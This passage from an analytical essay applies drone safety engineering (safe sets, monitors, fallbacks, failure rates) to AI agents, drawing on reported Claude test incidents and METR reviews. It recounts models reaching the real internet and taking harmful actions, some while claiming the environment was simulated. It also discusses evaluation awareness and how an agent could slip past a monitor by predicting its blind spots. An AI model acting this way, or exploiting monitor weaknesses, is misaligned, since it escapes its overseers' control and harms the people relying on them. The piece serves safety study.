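Recording both causes in order, as aviation investigators do, is a good way to settle such an argument. For the Birgenair crash, Belcastro listed the false airspeed reading and then the autopilot's response to it. Here the open connection came first and the models' response second. If an operator fixed only the connection, the models could respond the same way after the next configuration error, and if the operator only retrained the models, the connection would stay open and safety would depend on their good behaviour.

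The categories therefore carry over well, as does the STPA practice of tracing an unsafe command around the control loop. Finding the underlying fault is harder in a general-purpose agent. The drone's makers can look for a missing term in the reward, but Anthropic searched its training data and environments for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

### Limits without a safe set

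The remaining steps carry over less evenly:

| Step | Delivery drone | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable rate | One loss of control per 1,000 flight hours | No agreed rate, or even an agreed unit |
| Operating domain | Limits on place, height, wind and load | Possible for one job, but not for everything the model can do |
| Safe set | Calculated from position, speed and braking | Possible only for a few measurable limits |
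| Monitor | A stopping-distance calculation | Simple for access limits, but often another learned model for the rest |
| Fallback | A hand-written controller brakes to a hover | Usually a stop, followed by a person |

A dozen numbers can describe the drone's motion, and physics determines how they change. An agent's state would have to include the files on every machine it can reach, its permissions on each, and what people will do after reading its messages. Nobody has equations for how all of these change, so nobody can calculate which states still leave a way back to safety.

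For narrow limits, designers can calculate an equivalent of the drone's stopping distance. Suppose an agent may spend at most €500, in payments of up to €50 each, and three more payments can go through after the monitor orders a stop. The monitor must then give the order before the total passes €350.

No similar calculation exists for an email that contains a harmful mistake, because the agent can't stop it after sending it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. This distinction is a crude but useful substitute for a safe set. A designer could let an agent take reversible steps freely and require a person's approval for irreversible ones.

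### Rates without representative hours

SORA's test of 3,000 hours works because an hour of ordinary flight is a reasonable unit. What to count for an agent is much less clear. After the first three incidents, which involved six runs, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, which gives a rate of one run in 23,500. In August it found a fourth incident among records that this search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Those four incidents involved seven runs, or one in about 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower. When Anthropic recreated a test that could not be solved within its limits, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

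All three figures are correct, but none gives the rate for ordinary use. The 80% resembles the drone's failure rate in one dangerous wind, and an operator would also need to know how often that wind blows. Users give agents new kinds of work all the time, so even a good estimate could soon be out of date.

A clean record also depends on how well people look for incidents. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, assessed an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR wrote that it would have been less confident that the risk was low without several weeks of deployment free of major incidents. Anthropic later discovered that an early version of the same model had entered an outside system during a test in January, two months before the review. Because this did not happen in deployment, it does not contradict METR's reasoning, but it went unnoticed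 until August.

The drone is also easier to test because its network does not represent whether a flight is a test. An AI model may recognise a test from its wording or surroundings, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Suppose a model completes 3,000 test tasks without a dangerous action but recognises nine in ten as tests. It may behave as it would in real use only on the other 300. By the rule of three, those tasks give an upper limit of one dangerous action per 100 tasks instead of one per 1,000, and the tester may not know which 300 they are.

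The models in the Claude incidents made the opposite mistake, often describing the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic tried to measure whether two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, would do the same. The newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of the recreated tests, but always after stating that the environment was simulated. Because that statement was correct, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

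Without measured rates, developers describe risks in words. In its August report, Anthropic claims that one severe and undetected form of misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader could reasonably take these phrases to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and an 80% chance of mitigation, while another could reasonably take them to mean 10% and 50%. The first reader would get a 0.2% chance of catastrophe and the second 5%, which is 25 times higher. Putting numbers in the report would show readers where they disagree, though the numbers could still be inaccurate.

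### A monitor, but no simpler controller

The monitor transfers best to general-purpose agents where a limit is easy to state. A rule that blocks every connection outside the test network needs very little code, and engineers can check it without understanding the model. This rule would probably have prevented all four incidents.

Many harmful actions have no such signature. A program that deletes old files, for example, may be exactly what the user wanted. To judge such cases, developers often use another AI model as the monitor, and they then need evidence that the monitor works. Anthropic tested several monitors against the three incidents it had studied in depth. Classifiers from one of its products would have blocked all three, and those from another would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, but they come from only three incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about.

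One new monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. The delivery drone had the same weakness when its network and monitor shared a satellite receiver. An independent monitor for an agent would check the network connection directly instead of relying on what the model wrote about it.

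The fallback is the hardest part to transfer. Sha's Simplex architecture needs a simpler controller that can take over. A delivery drone can fall back to hovering, which is much simpler than delivering a parcel efficiently. But no hand-written program can finish an arbitrary task that a general-purpose model has begun. Developers can switch to an older, weaker model for some tasks, but that model is also a large network that nobody has proved safe.

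Stopping is usually the remaining option. An agent can stop halfway through a research summary without harm, but if it stops halfway through moving a company's customer records, they may be unusable. If the designer has the agent work on a copy, stopping leaves the original intact. Handing over to a person is slow, because someone who takes over after 20 hours has to work out what the agent did. If one fault stops hundreds of agents together, the people responsible for them could face the same kind of queue as Waymo's remote staff.

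### What outside reviewers could support

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of the safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

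Limited capability belongs on the right side of the drone's bow-tie. Arguing that an agent is safe because its capability is limited is like arguing that a drone is safe because it is too light to hurt anyone. That may be true, but it is little evidence of how often the drone loses control, and it no longer holds when the developer builds a heavier one. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from them, although it thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

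The October review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess the argument but not check most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

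### Whether safety engineering fits

Supporters of safety engineering can point out that the failures in the Claude incidents were ordinary. Other industries routinely check that a connection is closed, keep a written list of permitted systems and add a second barrier. Barrett and colleagues argue that hazard analysis offers a structured way to find the causes of lost control, including causes in organisations and in how people work with AI. Engineers can do this analysis without knowing failure rates, for example by examining what two barriers have in common.

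The main objection is that these methods assume a system that does not act against its safeguards. In the drone's failure-rate budget, the monitor missed 1% of the dangerous commands. That figure assumes that the causes of dangerous commands, such as gusts, occur independently of what the monitor would miss. If an agent could predict which actions the monitor would miss, and took only those harmful actions, all of them would get through. The miss rate would be 100 times the one in the budget, but tests with ordinary mistakes would still show a monitor that works 99% of the time.

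Barrett and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their framework does not address alignment, and they leave open whether it could apply to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra expects the industry will need shared technical standards, but thinks developers and outside investigators must first produce and publish far more evidence. On this view, a regulator who copied SORA's levels today would have no reliable evidence to base them on.

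The incidents fit the first position better. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. But its wider search started from signs of internet access, so it would be poor evidence about harmful behaviour that didn't require that access.

The objection is strongest against arguments that multiply probabilities, and much weaker against limits that hold whatever the model does. Sayyed and Sinha's bound on the learned command was a limit of this kind. The equivalents for an agent are a closed network, narrow permissions and a shutdown switch that the agent can't reach. Security engineers design against human intruders in much the same way. These limits make the agent less useful, since an agent without internet access can't book a flight or order a spare part. Whenever a company adds a permission to make the agent more useful,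 it gives up a limit that it could have relied on without trusting the model.
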